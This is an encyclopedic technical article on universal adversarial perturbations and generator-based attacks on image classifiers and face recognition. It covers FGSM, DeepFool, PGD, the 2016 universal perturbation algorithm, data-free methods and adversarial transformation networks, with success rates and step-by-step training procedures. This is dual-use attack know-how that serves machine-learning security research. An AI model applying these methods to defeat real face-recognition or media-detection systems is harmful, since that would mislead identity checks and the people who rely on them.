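# Universal adversarial perturbations and generator-based attacks on image recognition systems

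## Adversarial examples, recognition systems and the measures of success

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single faint pattern that makes an image classifier change its answer when added to almost any photograph. Generator-based attacks also fool classifiers, but they use a neural network that, once trained, produces perturbations in a single pass with no further optimisation. Both methods grew out of a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, which showed that tiny deliberate changes to an image can make an otherwise accurate neural network misclassify it. Universal perturbations date from 2016, and the first networks trained to make adversarial images date from 2017. By 2022 researchers had used both methods to attack face recognition, where a trained generator needed about three thousandths of a second per photograph.

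Both approaches do the heavy computation before the attacker has the victim's image. Experiments are needed to show whether the result also works on images, models and cameras not used in training, and the published numbers are easy to misread without knowing what they measure.

### From image to label, from face to vector

A computer represents a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels (a common size for classifiers) as a list of 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255 for each pixel. A classifier turns this list into one score per class. ImageNet, the photograph collection used for testing in most of this research, has 1,000 classes. The label is the class with the highest score, k(x) = argmaxₖ fₖ(x), where x is the image and fₖ(x) its score for class k. A decision boundary lies wherever the two highest scores tie, and an attack fools the classifier by moving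 an image across one.

Face recognition cannot work from a fixed list of classes, because most of the people it has to recognise never appeared in its training data. *ReFace* (Hussain, Huster and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual system, in which software finds and crops the face and a network maps the crop to an embedding, a vector that represents the face. Training pulls the embeddings of one person together and pushes those of different people apart. The system compares faces by the cosine distance between their embeddings, which grows with the angle between the two vectors.

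Such a system performs either verification or identification. In verification it takes two photographs and reports a match if their embeddings lie closer than a set threshold, as when a gate compares a traveller with a passport picture. In identification it takes one photograph, the probe, and finds the nearest embedding in a gallery of known people. An attacker therefore has to move the embedding rather than cross a class boundary. The embedding must move past the threshold in verification, or end up nearer to a stranger in the gallery than to the right person in identification.

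### Small changes and how to bound them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that random noise of the same size often has essentially no effect, because the changes it causes in the model's scores tend to cancel out.

The perturbation budget limits how much an attacker may change an image. An L-infinity budget caps the change to any single pixel value. With a budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, a value of 120 can become anything from 110 to 130. Many authors rescale images to run from 0 to 1, where the same budget is 10/255, or about 0.039. The budget of 0.03 that Hussain and colleagues used against face recognition equals 7.65 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. An L2 budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole change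 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), so an attacker may alter a few pixels heavily or many pixels lightly.

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) used budgets of 10 in L-infinity and 2,000 in L2, and many later papers kept them. Each budget is about 4% of the corresponding measure for an average ImageNet picture, which has a largest value of about 250 and a Euclidean length of about 50,000. The L-infinity budget allows a greater Euclidean length, however, because changing every value of a 224 by 224 picture by 10 gives a length of about 3,880, nearly double the L2 budget. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a distortion of 4% as often slightly perceptible, which is why the literature says "quasi-imperceptible". Whatever the budget, the attacker also clips the perturbed picture so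 that every value stays between 0 and 255.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the system gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. In *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020) call these dodging, where the system takes the face for anybody else, and impersonation, where it takes the face for a chosen person. Dodging is easier because many different wrong answers count as success.

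Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the target model's gradients, which give the direction to change each pixel in order to change the output. A transfer attack uses the gradients of another model, the surrogate, and relies on the perturbation also working on the target. Papers often call transfer attacks "black-box", a broader term that also covers attackers who send the target thousands of queries and study its outputs.

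### Attacks that start afresh for every image

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, alters an image in a single step. It computes the gradient of the model's training loss with respect to the image, keeps only the sign for each pixel value, and moves every value by the full budget ε in that direction: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ). The reasoning comes from linear models. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs with average weight size m, changing every input by ε in the right direction shifts the score by εmn, which grows with n even though each input changes by only ε. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a budget of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale made one of their neural networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. A budget this large is tolerable only because the digits are nearly black and white.

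*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) presents an algorithm that searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted label. For a classifier with two classes and a flat boundary f(x) = wᵀx + b = 0, the shortest way across is a perpendicular step of −f(x)w/‖w‖². Real boundaries are curved, so the algorithm approximates them as flat near the current image, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes, usually in fewer than three rounds. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's Euclidean length, against 4.7% for FGSM with its step set just large enough to fool the model on 90% of images. DeepFool took 800 milliseconds per image, compared with 80 for FGSM.

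Projected gradient descent (PGD) returns to a fixed budget and searches it more thoroughly. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start at a random point within the budget, take a small signed-gradient step, pull the result back if it falls outside the budget, and repeat. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they trained with seven steps of size 2 under a budget of 8, so the steps could add up to more than the budget and need pulling back. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They concluded that other gradient-based methods would be unlikely to find much better attacks, and PGD has been the standard attack for comparison ever since.

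The same experiments show how much access to the target network strengthens an attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, and it classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Seven steps of white-box PGD reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. When they computed the attack on a separate copy, also trained on adversarial examples, accuracy fell only to 64.2%. When the surrogate was a copy trained only on clean images, accuracy was 86.0%. A transfer attack can thus fail almost completely when the surrogate doesn't closely resemble the target.

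Each step of PGD needs a forward pass through the model to compute the output and a backward pass to compute the gradient. The steps must run in sequence because each starts from the result of the previous one, and the attacker must repeat the whole process for every new photograph. Hussain and colleagues timed PGD at 3.73 seconds per face on a graphics processor and about six minutes on an ordinary processor. Both times are far longer than the 40 milliseconds available for each frame of video at 25 frames per second.

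### Three things that go by "image-agnostic"

One solution is to optimise in advance. The literature uses overlapping terms, especially "image-agnostic" and "universal", for several kinds of advance work that differ in what they allow an attacker to do.

In the simplest case, the attacker adds one fixed perturbation δ to every image. A noise-conditioned generator is a network that turns random numbers into such perturbations. The one in Hayes and Danezis (2017), *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, takes 100 random numbers at a time. Because the network never receives the image under attack, each perturbation it produces is universal. An image-conditioned generator takes in the image and computes a perturbation, or a whole altered image, to suit it. Its output therefore depends on the image, and only the network stays the same from one image to the next.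 Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, stress that once trained, such a generator runs on any input without gradients or further access to the target.

| Attack | What is learned in advance | What is computed per image | Access needed at attack time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-image attack such as PGD (for comparison) | Nothing | A new optimisation | The image, and the gradients of the target or a surrogate |
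| Fixed pattern | One perturbation | One addition | No model access; the pattern can be ready before the image exists |
| Noise-conditioned generator | A network from noise to perturbations | One addition, plus a forward pass if a fresh pattern is wanted | No model access; patterns can be ready before the image exists |
| Image-conditioned generator | A network from images to perturbations or altered images | One forward pass | The image, but no model access |

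The last column applies only to the moment of attack. The attacker still needs a model, either the target or a surrogate, to learn the pattern or train the generator beforehand.

The names used in the literature do not match these distinctions. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) divides universal attacks into "noise-based" and "generator-based". In a noise-based attack, the attacker optimises a pattern directly, with no generator and no random input. The generator-based group includes the method from *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017), which has one version that starts from a noise pattern and another that takes each image as input.

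### What the success figures count

The usual measure for classifiers is the fooling rate, the share of images x whose predicted label k(x) changes when the attacker adds the perturbation δ, so that k(x + δ) ≠ k(x). This rate does not depend on whether the original label was correct. The error rate is the share of perturbed images whose predicted label differs from the true one, so it also counts mistakes the model would have made without the perturbation.

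Hayes and Danezis report error rates. One of their targets, the ImageNet classifier VGG-19, correctly classifies 71.03% of clean images, so before any attack its error rate is 0.29 and its fooling rate is zero. In a sample of 100 images, the model would get about 71 right and 29 wrong. If a perturbation changed the labels of 60 of the 71 and 12 of the 29, and two of those 12 became correct, the fooling rate would be 72%. The error rate would be 87%, counting the 60 newly misclassified images and the 27 that were already misclassified and remained so.

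The fooling rate can also exceed the error rate, because a change from one wrong label to another raises only the fooling rate. For example, *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) lists a fooling rate of 43.6% on VGG-19 for Fast Feature Fool, a method by Mopuri and colleagues that builds a universal pattern without any training images. Hayes and Danezis ran the method themselves and measured an error rate of 41.1%, only 12 points above the model's error rate on unperturbed images. The two figures come from separate experiments and need not match exactly, but both are far higher than the loss in accuracy.

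For strong attacks, the share of labels changed is close to the error rate. Poursaeed and colleagues report that their image-conditioned generator, attacking VGG-19 at a budget of 10, changed 84.1% of labels and left the model with 14.6% accuracy, an error rate of 85.4%. For weak results, which include many transfer results, readers have to check which measure a paper uses.

For targeted attacks, the measure is the target success rate (also "targeted fooling rate" or "target accuracy"), the share of perturbed images that receive the attacker's chosen label. Weng and colleagues exclude images that already belong to the chosen class, whereas the formula in Zhang and colleagues' survey counts every image. The difference hardly matters with 1,000 equally common classes, but with ten, the survey's formula would give a rate of about 10% for an accurate classifier even without an attack.

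Face recognition needs its own measures, on which a lower score means a more successful attack. For identification, rank-1 accuracy is the share of probes whose nearest gallery face belongs to the right person. Hussain and colleagues ran 100,000 such tests on 1,000 random galleries of 100 people each, perturbing only the probe. Their models scored between 77% and 85% without an attack, compared with 1% for guessing.

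For verification they report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots true matches against false matches as the acceptance threshold varies. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen pair of photographs of one person lies closer together than a randomly chosen pair of photographs of different people. A perfect system scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The clean models scored 0.98 or 0.99. An attack can push the AUC well below 0.5 by moving a face's embedding so far that two photographs of the same person lie farther apart than photographs of strangers. Verification accuracy, the share of correct decisions at one fixed threshold, can't fall nearly as far, because half the test pairs show different people and a system that rejects every pair still gets those right. One white-box attack in the same experiments lowered the AUC to 0.03 while accuracy stood at 48.8%.

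## 2016: one perturbation for almost every image

DeepFool and PGD compute a new perturbation for each photograph, and neither method gives a reason to expect that one photograph's perturbation will work on another. In 2016 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that a single pattern can change the labels that a network assigns to most photographs. Three of the four researchers had written DeepFool the year before, and they used it as the main step of the new algorithm.

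### Two conditions and a loop

"Universal adversarial perturbations" defines a universal perturbation v by two conditions. It must stay within a budget ξ, ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ, and it must change the label of a randomly drawn natural image x with high probability, P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ. Here δ, which stood for the perturbation itself in the previous section, is the share of images that may keep their label. With δ = 0.2, for example, the perturbation has to change at least 80% of labels. It doesn't have to be the smallest perturbation that does so.

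The algorithm builds v from a set of sample images:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image and add the current v. If its label has already changed, move on.
3. If not, run DeepFool from the perturbed image to find the smallest extra step that takes it across the nearest decision boundary.
4. Add that step to v and project the result back into the budget. For an L2 budget this means shrinking the whole pattern to length ξ, and for an L-infinity budget it means clipping every value to the range from −ξ to ξ.
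5. After a full pass through the images, measure the fooling rate on them. Stop if it exceeds 1 − δ, and otherwise begin another pass.

Each step is computed for one image and can undo what an earlier step achieved for another. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* that the passes are not guaranteed to reach the target.

### A toy case, and why many classes matter

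In a toy example, each image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a classifier outputs A if x₁ + x₂ > 0 and B otherwise. The boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, so a DeepFool step perpendicular to it changes both pixels by the same amount.

The first image is (1, 0). Its sum is 1, so the classifier answers A. The smallest change that brings the sum down to 0 subtracts 0.5 from each pixel, so v = (−0.5, −0.5). The second image, (0.5, 1), is also classified as A. Adding v gives (0, 0.5), whose sum is still positive, so the algorithm subtracts another 0.25 from each pixel and v becomes (−0.75, −0.75). With this v added, the classifier answers B for both images. The first becomes (0.25, −0.75), with a sum of −0.5, and the second becomes (−0.25, 0.25), with a sum of 0. Any L-infinity budget of 0.75 or more leaves v unchanged.

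If a third image, (−1, −1), is added and the classifier calls it B, no single v can fool all three. The pattern lowers the third image's sum from −2 to −3.5, pushing it farther from the boundary. To change its label, the two values of v would have to add up to more than 2, while the first two images need them to add up to −1.5 or less. Given a large enough budget, the algorithm would move v to just beyond (1, 1) to fool the third image and would no longer fool the first two. On the next pass it would return v to (−0.75, −0.75) and repeat the cycle. The algorithm measures the fooling rate only at the end of a pass, so the measured rate would be one in three each time, or two in three if the third image came first in the order.

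With a straight boundary between two equally common classes, then, no pattern, however large, can change more than half of the labels. A third class removes this limit. If the labels are dog, cat and bird, a pattern that raises the "bird" score above the other two changes every "dog" and "cat" label to "bird", and only images already labeled "bird" keep their label. With 1,000 equally common labels, a pattern that gave every image the same label would have a fooling rate of 99.9%.

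Real networks have curved decision boundaries, so the two-class ceiling does not strictly apply to them. An attacker may also care about errors in only one direction. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) gives an example with a detector that classifies pictures as real or AI-generated. One fixed pattern, confined to a band of the picture, made about 35% of the generated pictures pass as real. The detector's AUC was still 0.923, and perturbations computed for each image were more effective.

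### Results on ImageNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each pattern from 10,000 ImageNet training images, an average of ten per class, and tested it on the 50,000 validation images, which the algorithm had not used. The six networks they attacked ranged in depth from eight layers (CaffeNet and VGG-F) to 152 (ResNet-152).

| Network on which the pattern was computed | Fooling rate there, L2 budget 2,000 | Fooling rate there, L-infinity budget 10 | Lowest and highest fooling rate on the other five networks |
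|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 53.6% to 73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% |

Random noise produces far lower fooling rates than these. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, added uniform noise within the same L-infinity budget and changed between 8.4% and 12.9% of labels on the same six architectures. The 2016 perturbations also worked almost as well on unseen images as on their sample images, where fooling rates were at most 2.4 percentage points higher.

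In the two middle columns, the L2 patterns fooled more images than the L-infinity patterns on the four deeper networks, although the L-infinity budget allows nearly twice the Euclidean length. An L2 pattern can change some pixels by more than 10, which could explain part of the gap. But later methods fooled VGG-16 on more than 94% of images within the L-infinity budget, so the 2016 algorithm fell well short of what that budget allows.

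A network has many such patterns. Shuffling the sample images into five different orders produced five different patterns for GoogLeNet. These looked alike in texture but were almost perpendicular as vectors, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1. Training a network on a few patterns therefore gives it little protection against others. Retraining VGG-F on a pool of ten only lowered the fooling rate of a newly computed pattern from 93.7% to 76.2%.

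### How many images the algorithm needs

A pattern computed from only 500 images still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set, even though at least half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had no image in the sample. *Universal adversarial perturbations* interprets this as evidence that the pattern captures something general about the network, which it attributes to correlations between the decision boundaries around different images.

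*Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) later reported lower fooling rates for the 2016 algorithm. With 500 images, the algorithm reached 16.6% on GoogLeNet and 19.1% on ResNet-152, not far above random noise, but 57.3% on the shallower AlexNet. The paper's own method reached 68.3% on GoogLeNet with the same number of images, so 500 images contain enough information for a strong universal pattern, and the 2016 algorithm extracts only part of it. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, Khrulkov and Oseledets needed only 64 images for a fooling rate of about 60% on VGG-19. Their method looks for the pixel changes to which a network's internal features respond most strongly, and does not use DeepFool.

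The number of passes also matters. Shafahi and colleagues ran the original authors' code with 5,000 images and stopped it after ten passes. VGG-16 classified 70.9% of clean validation images correctly and 36.0% of the perturbed ones. Most of those correct labels on perturbed images must be unchanged from the clean images, so the fooling rate was probably not much above 64%, compared with 78.3% in the original experiment.

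### From one network to another

The last column of the table shows how well the attacks transferred. The VGG-19 pattern changed at least 53% of labels on every other network tested, and the VGG-16 pattern at least 55%. "Universal adversarial perturbations" calls such patterns "doubly universal" because they work across both images and networks. Transfer from GoogLeNet was much weaker, at 39% to 46%, so the choice of surrogate matters a lot.

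These figures depend on more than the architecture. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, a perturbation computed on VGG-19 with the 2016 algorithm changed 77.8% of that network's labels, the same as in the original paper. But it fooled ResNet-152 on only 28.5% of images and GoogLeNet on 35.2%, while the original paper reported 58.0% and 53.6%. The two groups may have used differently trained copies of the networks. Whatever the cause, an attacker who knows only the target's architecture cannot count on the 53%.

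### The labels into which images fall

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph to show which labels GoogLeNet gives perturbed images. Each point is a label, and an arrow runs from label i to label j if most images of class i receive label j after the perturbation. The graph has separate clusters, and nearly all arrows within each cluster lead to the same label. GoogLeNet gives most of the perturbed images one of a few such dominant labels.

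The dominant labels were not chosen by anyone, but emerged as DeepFool's steps added up, each moving an image across its nearest decision boundary. "Universal adversarial perturbations" suggests that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images, which would make them easy to reach from many starting points. This agrees with the toy case, where a fixed pattern works well when it can push images of many classes toward the same label, but fails on images that already have that label.

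### Patterns made without images

The 2016 algorithm needs images like those the target network was trained on. In *Fast Feature Fool*, Mopuri and Garg (2017) ran it with scene photographs from Places-205 to attack networks trained on ImageNet. The fooling rate was 73.1% on CaffeNet but only 28.2% on GoogLeNet. An attacker who doesn't know the target's training data seems to be at a serious disadvantage.

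Their alternative, Fast Feature Fool, uses no images to compute the pattern. Without an image there is no label to change, so the method aims at the layers in between. A convolutional network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which responds to certain features with positive numbers called activations. Fast Feature Fool feeds the pattern v into the network by itself and adjusts it to make the activations as large as possible at every convolutional layer, by minimising

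Loss = −log (l̄₁(v) × l̄₂(v) × … × l̄ₖ(v)),

where l̄ᵢ(v) is the mean activation at layer i and K is the number of layers. The product rewards a rise at all layers together. Two layers with mean activations of 1 and 9 have the same sum as two layers with 5 and 5, but the products are 9 and 25. When someone later adds the pattern to a photograph, the spurious activations at each layer disturb the input to the next, until the last layers can no longer tell what the photograph shows.

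The search starts from random noise and clips the pattern to the allowed limit after each update. Many values soon reach that limit of 10, where further updates in the same direction have no effect, so the method shrinks the pattern to half its range every 300 steps. The process took one to two minutes on a graphics processor, while the 2016 algorithm took one to four hours for the same networks.

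The loss in strength was large on deeper networks. Fast Feature Fool changed 81.6% of labels on VGG-F and 80.9% on CaffeNet, but 56.4% on GoogLeNet, 47.1% on VGG-16 and 43.6% on VGG-19. Mopuri and Garg stress that their patterns keep their strength better on a network of the same architecture trained on Places-205. For VGG-16, the fooling rate shifted by 4 points, compared with 19 for the 2016 pattern. But the 2016 pattern started at 78.3%, so losing 19 points leaves it at about 59%, still more than Fast Feature Fool achieved on either version of VGG-16.

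GD-UAP, the successor that Mopuri and colleagues published in 2018, replaces the mean activation with the Euclidean length of all activations in a layer. More importantly, it can add the pattern to random noise with the average and range of real photographs. A pattern by itself has values between −10 and 10, whereas a photograph has values up to 255, and a network may respond quite differently to the two. Adding the noise raised the fooling rate on GoogLeNet from 58.6% to 71.4% and on VGG-16 from 45.5% to 63.1%. On ResNet-152, GD-UAP reached only 37.3%, less than half of the 84.0% that the 2016 algorithm achieved with images. Increasing activations is an indirect way to cause errors, and a network's layers can be disturbed a good deal without changing its output.

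The indirect goal has the advantage of also applying to networks that do not classify, because its objective uses no labels. Mopuri and colleagues used it on a network that estimates distances from a single photograph, and the share of pixels with an estimate close to the true distance fell from 82.9% to 46.0%.

The name "data-free" is slightly inaccurate for both methods. They compute the updates without images, but periodically test the pattern on 1,000 images to decide which version to keep. For its ImageNet targets, GD-UAP takes these images from a different dataset, Pascal VOC.

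Later methods have recovered much of the lost strength. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) starts from the observation that a universal pattern resembles a picture with contents of its own. The network DenseNet-121 classified one of the paper's patterns, shown by itself, as a "safe", and enlarged pieces of it as "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". The paper's method, PSP-UAP, cuts pieces out of the unfinished pattern (with noise added), enlarges them and uses them as training images. It also rotates, rescales or shuffles them and gives more weight to those that the pattern disturbs least. Within the usual budget of 10, it changed 85.7% of labels on ResNet-152 and an average of 90.0% on five networks.

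### Optimising the pattern directly

Attackers who do have images no longer need DeepFool either. Shafahi and colleagues train the pattern as if it were a network's weights. They add it to a small batch of images, compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to the pattern, and take a step that increases the loss. They then project the pattern back into the budget and move on to the next batch. Each step uses the whole batch but needs only one gradient computation, whereas DeepFool needs several for every image.

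In the plain version of this idea, the training loss has no upper limit, so a pattern could raise the average loss without bound by making the network extremely wrong about one image. Shafahi and colleagues cap the loss for each image, so making the network even more wrong about a thoroughly fooled image no longer raises the average. With the same 5,000 images and ten passes as in their run of the 2016 algorithm, they reduced the accuracy of VGG-16 to 22.5% instead of 36.0%, and that of Inception-V1 (another name for GoogLeNet) to 19.8% instead of 40.7%. The computation took 16 minutes for VGG-16 and 8 for Inception-V1, compared with 101 and 164 for the 2016 algorithm.

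In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) combined mini-batches with Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks, and a capped loss based on the gap between class scores. Fooling rates on their five networks rose to between 88.9% and 96.2%. Liu and colleagues then found a weakness in methods that use only the sign of each gradient. If one batch gives a gradient of 0.70 for a pixel and the next gives −0.01, the two signed steps cancel, although the two gradients add up to a clear increase. Their method, SGA, adds up the gradients from many small batches before taking the sign.

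By 2021, mini-batch optimisation was the simple option for researchers who wanted a universal perturbation for some purpose other than a stronger attack. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) uses mini-batch PGD on a small set of images because the method is simple and the study did not require the strongest possible attack. Researchers are still exploring other search methods, and *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) proposes an evolutionary algorithm.

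The table gives fooling rates for patterns tested on the network used to compute them, with an L-infinity budget of 10. The first column of results is for AlexNet or the closely related CaffeNet.

| Method | Images used to compute the pattern | AlexNet or CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 algorithm | ImageNet | 93.3% | 78.9% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 84.0% |
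| Fast Feature Fool (2017) | None | 80.9% | 56.4% | 47.1% | 43.6% | – |
| GD-UAP with noise (2018) | None | 87.0% | 71.4% | 63.1% | 64.7% | 37.3% |
| Mini-batches with Adam (2020) | ImageNet | 96.2% | 88.9% | 94.3% | 95.0% | 90.1% |
| Mini-batches with Adam, targeted (2020) | COCO | 89.9% | 76.8% | 92.2% | 91.6% | 79.9% |
| SGA with momentum (2023) | ImageNet | 97.4% | 92.1% | 98.4% | 97.7% | 94.0% |
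| PSP-UAP (2025) | None | 91.8% | 81.4% | 96.3% | 94.7% | 85.7% |

The row for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, weakens the earlier belief that an attack using images needs the target's own training images. Zhang and colleagues found only a marginal difference between using ImageNet images and using images from three unrelated collections. The 2016 algorithm therefore does poorly with photographs the target wasn't trained on because of how it uses them. Photographs still helped, since plain white images and random noise gave weaker patterns.

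For these patterns, Zhang and colleagues also chose the dominant label. A pattern computed on VGG-16 with COCO images and the target label "sea lion" changed the labels of 93.6% of ImageNet images, and 82.9% of all images were classified as "sea lion". On GoogLeNet, the same pattern still changed 41.3% of labels, but only 0.02% of images were classified as "sea lion". Even on VGG-19, which is closely related to VGG-16, the share was only 13.7%. An attacker without access to the target model could therefore use these patterns to cause errors but had little control over which labels the model assigned.

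Untargeted attacks improved less on other networks than on the attacker's own. Liu and colleagues' VGG-19 pattern, made with SGA and momentum, fooled VGG-16 on 95.5% of images but AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 on only 51% to 57%. Access to ImageNet images gives no clear advantage in transfer. Lee and colleagues compared SGA with PSP-UAP, their image-free method. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, SGA did better on ResNet-152 itself (94.0% to 85.7%), but PSP-UAP did better on all four other networks, including GoogLeNet (76.0% to 64.1%). With GoogLeNet as the surrogate, SGA did better on three of the other four.

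## March 2017: the first adversarial transformation networks

A universal perturbation is the same for every image, so it cannot adapt to a particular one. In March 2017 Baluja and Fischer, both at Google Research, described what they called adversarial transformation networks (ATNs), which take an image and output an adversarial version of it. They published a conference version of the work, *Learning to Attack*, in April 2018.

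The ATN paper appeared in March 2017, five months after Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced universal perturbations and before most other attacks that train a generator. Hayes and Danezis followed in August, and Poursaeed and colleagues in December, the same month as *NAG*, which models the whole range of universal perturbations that fool a given classifier. Hu and Tan had already used the idea outside image recognition in February 2017, when they trained a generator to disguise malicious software from detection programs (*Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*). Hussain and colleagues published a version of ATNs aimed at face recognition in 2022.

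### Fast style transfer as the model

Baluja and Fischer present their method as the counterpart of fast style transfer, in which a network redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. The original technique, introduced in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015), was slow. It starts from an image of random noise and adjusts the pixels by gradient descent to reduce a weighted sum of two losses. The content loss measures how far the features a classifier detects in the new image are from those it detects in the photograph. The style loss measures how much the new image differs from the painting in which features tend to occur together, regardless of where they appear. As in PGD, the classifier's weights stay fixed.

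In 2016 two groups replaced the descent with a trained network. In *Texture Networks*, Ulyanov, Lebedev and colleagues (2016) trained a generator to reduce both losses, using the gradients to change its weights instead of the pixels. Each style needed its own generator, which took about two hours to train. In a test on textures, the generator produced an image in about 20 milliseconds, while optimisation needed about 10 seconds to reach a comparable loss.

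Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei (2016) report in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution* that their network took 0.015 seconds per picture, while 500 steps of optimisation took 15.86 seconds, more than 1,000 times as long. However, the network only matched the loss that optimisation reached after 50 to 100 steps. Since 100 steps took 3.17 seconds, the network was about 100 to 200 times faster for the same loss.

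An attacker who uses an ATN makes the same trade-off, gaining speed but accepting output that may be worse than a fresh optimisation would find for each image.

### Training against a frozen classifier

Let f be the target classifier, which turns an image into a list of class probabilities, and g the generator, with weights θ. Baluja and Fischer choose θ to minimise

Σᵢ [ β · L_X(g(xᵢ), xᵢ) + L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), f(xᵢ)) ],

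where the sum runs over the training images xᵢ. The image loss L_X measures how far the altered picture is from the original. Baluja and Fischer use Euclidean distance, though they note that a measure closer to human perception would be better. The output loss L_Y measures how far the classifier's answer is from the one the attacker wants. The weight β sets the price of changing the image. Without L_Y the best generator would simply copy its input.

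For a generator that aims at target class t, one training step runs as follows:

1. Pass the image x through the classifier and record its probabilities y.
2. Edit y into the output the attacker wants, in which class t comes first.
3. Pass x through the generator to get the altered image x′, and pass x′ through the classifier.
4. Compute the two losses, send the gradient back through the classifier into the generator, and update only the generator's weights.

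The procedure needs no true labels, because it derives the desired output from the classifier's own prediction. It needs the classifier's gradients during training, so the attack is white-box at that stage.

FGSM needs a forward and a backward pass through the target for each image, whereas an ATN needs one forward pass through the generator. Baluja and Fischer conclude from this count that an ATN is faster than even FGSM as long as the generator is not much larger than the target. They give no timings, and their ImageNet generators ranged from 3.4 million to 233.7 million parameters, so this condition is not automatically met. Hussain and colleagues later measured their face version and found it roughly 10,000 times faster than PGD.

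### The reranking function

An attacker could ask for an output of 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class. Baluja and Fischer ask for less. Their reranking function r raises the target's probability to α times the current highest one, leaves the rest alone, and rescales the list so that it adds up to 1:

r(y, t) = norm(y′), with y′ₜ = α · max(y) and y′ₖ = yₖ for every other class k.

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the third class is the target, and α = 1.5, the value used in all the experiments. Replacing the third entry with α times the highest probability, 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05, gives (0.7, 0.2, 1.05). Dividing each entry by their sum, 1.95, gives (0.36, 0.10, 0.54).

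The target now comes first, and the other two classes keep their order. The new list is also closer to the original output of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), at a Euclidean distance of 0.56, compared with 1.16 for the all-or-nothing request (0, 0, 1). Baluja and Fischer expected a smaller change in the output to require a smaller change in the image. The drawback is that the target's probability is only one and a half times that of the original class.

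### Adding to the image or redrawing it

The same objective can train two kinds of generator. A perturbation ATN computes a change G(x) and adds it to the image x, giving x′ = tanh(x + G(x)). An adversarial autoencoding ATN reconstructs the whole image from its internal features, as an ordinary autoencoder does, but the output loss pushes the reconstruction toward the target class.

Both designs end in tanh, a function that maps any number to between −1 and 1, the range of valid pixel values here. This keeps the result a valid image without limiting how much any pixel changes. As written, the formula for the perturbation ATN alters an image even when G(x) is zero. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, a pure white value would fall from 255 to about 225 on the usual scale unless G(x) compensated.

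A network that generates a change to add to the picture can easily leave most of the picture alone, but one that redraws the picture has to reproduce every edge and texture, and some of its error has nothing to do with the attack. In the ImageNet experiments, the redrawing networks lost fine detail and smoothed sharp boundaries. Baluja and Fischer point out that these poorly copied areas also give the generator a place to put the adversarial signal. Extra changes around the edges of a dog's face add little to the image loss because the copy would be poor there anyway, and the generators often left the plain sky behind the dog almost untouched.

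### Handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST and a small classifier with 98.6% accuracy. Baluja and Fischer tried three generator architectures, each with three values of β, and trained ten redrawing generators for each combination, one per target digit. The table shows how often the classifier gave the altered image the target label, averaged over the ten targets. It excludes images that the classifier already gave that label before they were altered.

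| Generator architecture | β = 0.010 | β = 0.005 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers only | 69.1% | 84.1% | 95.9% |
| Convolutional layers, then fully connected | 61.8% | 77.7% | 89.2% |
| Convolutional layers, then deconvolutional | 66.6% | 82.5% | 91.4% |

(A fully connected layer links every input value to every output value, and a deconvolutional layer enlarges a small grid of features into a bigger one.)

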